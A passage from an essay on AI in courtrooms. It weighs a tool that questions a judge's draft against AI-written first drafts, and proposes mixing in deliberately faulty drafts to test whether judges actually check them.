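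A court could instead ask the model for the best case against the judge's draft. The tool the European Commission treats as exempt does a mild version of this. It reads a finished draft and lists the questions the judge hasn't dealt with. The judge still has to hear the mother, read the file and make up her own mind before the machine contributes anything. This is probably the best arrangement for anyone who agrees with Sumption, but it saves very little time, and saving time is the main reason courts want AI.

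Courts that let a machine write the first draft could at least find out whether judges are checking it. Airport security systems add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real luggage, to keep staff alert and measure how many they miss. A court could mix deliberately faulty drafts in with the real ones and withdraw them before they reached anyone else. If judges approved most of the faulty drafts, the court would know it needed more judges or fewer drafts. But a judge could catch every faulty draft without feeling anything for the people in the real cases.
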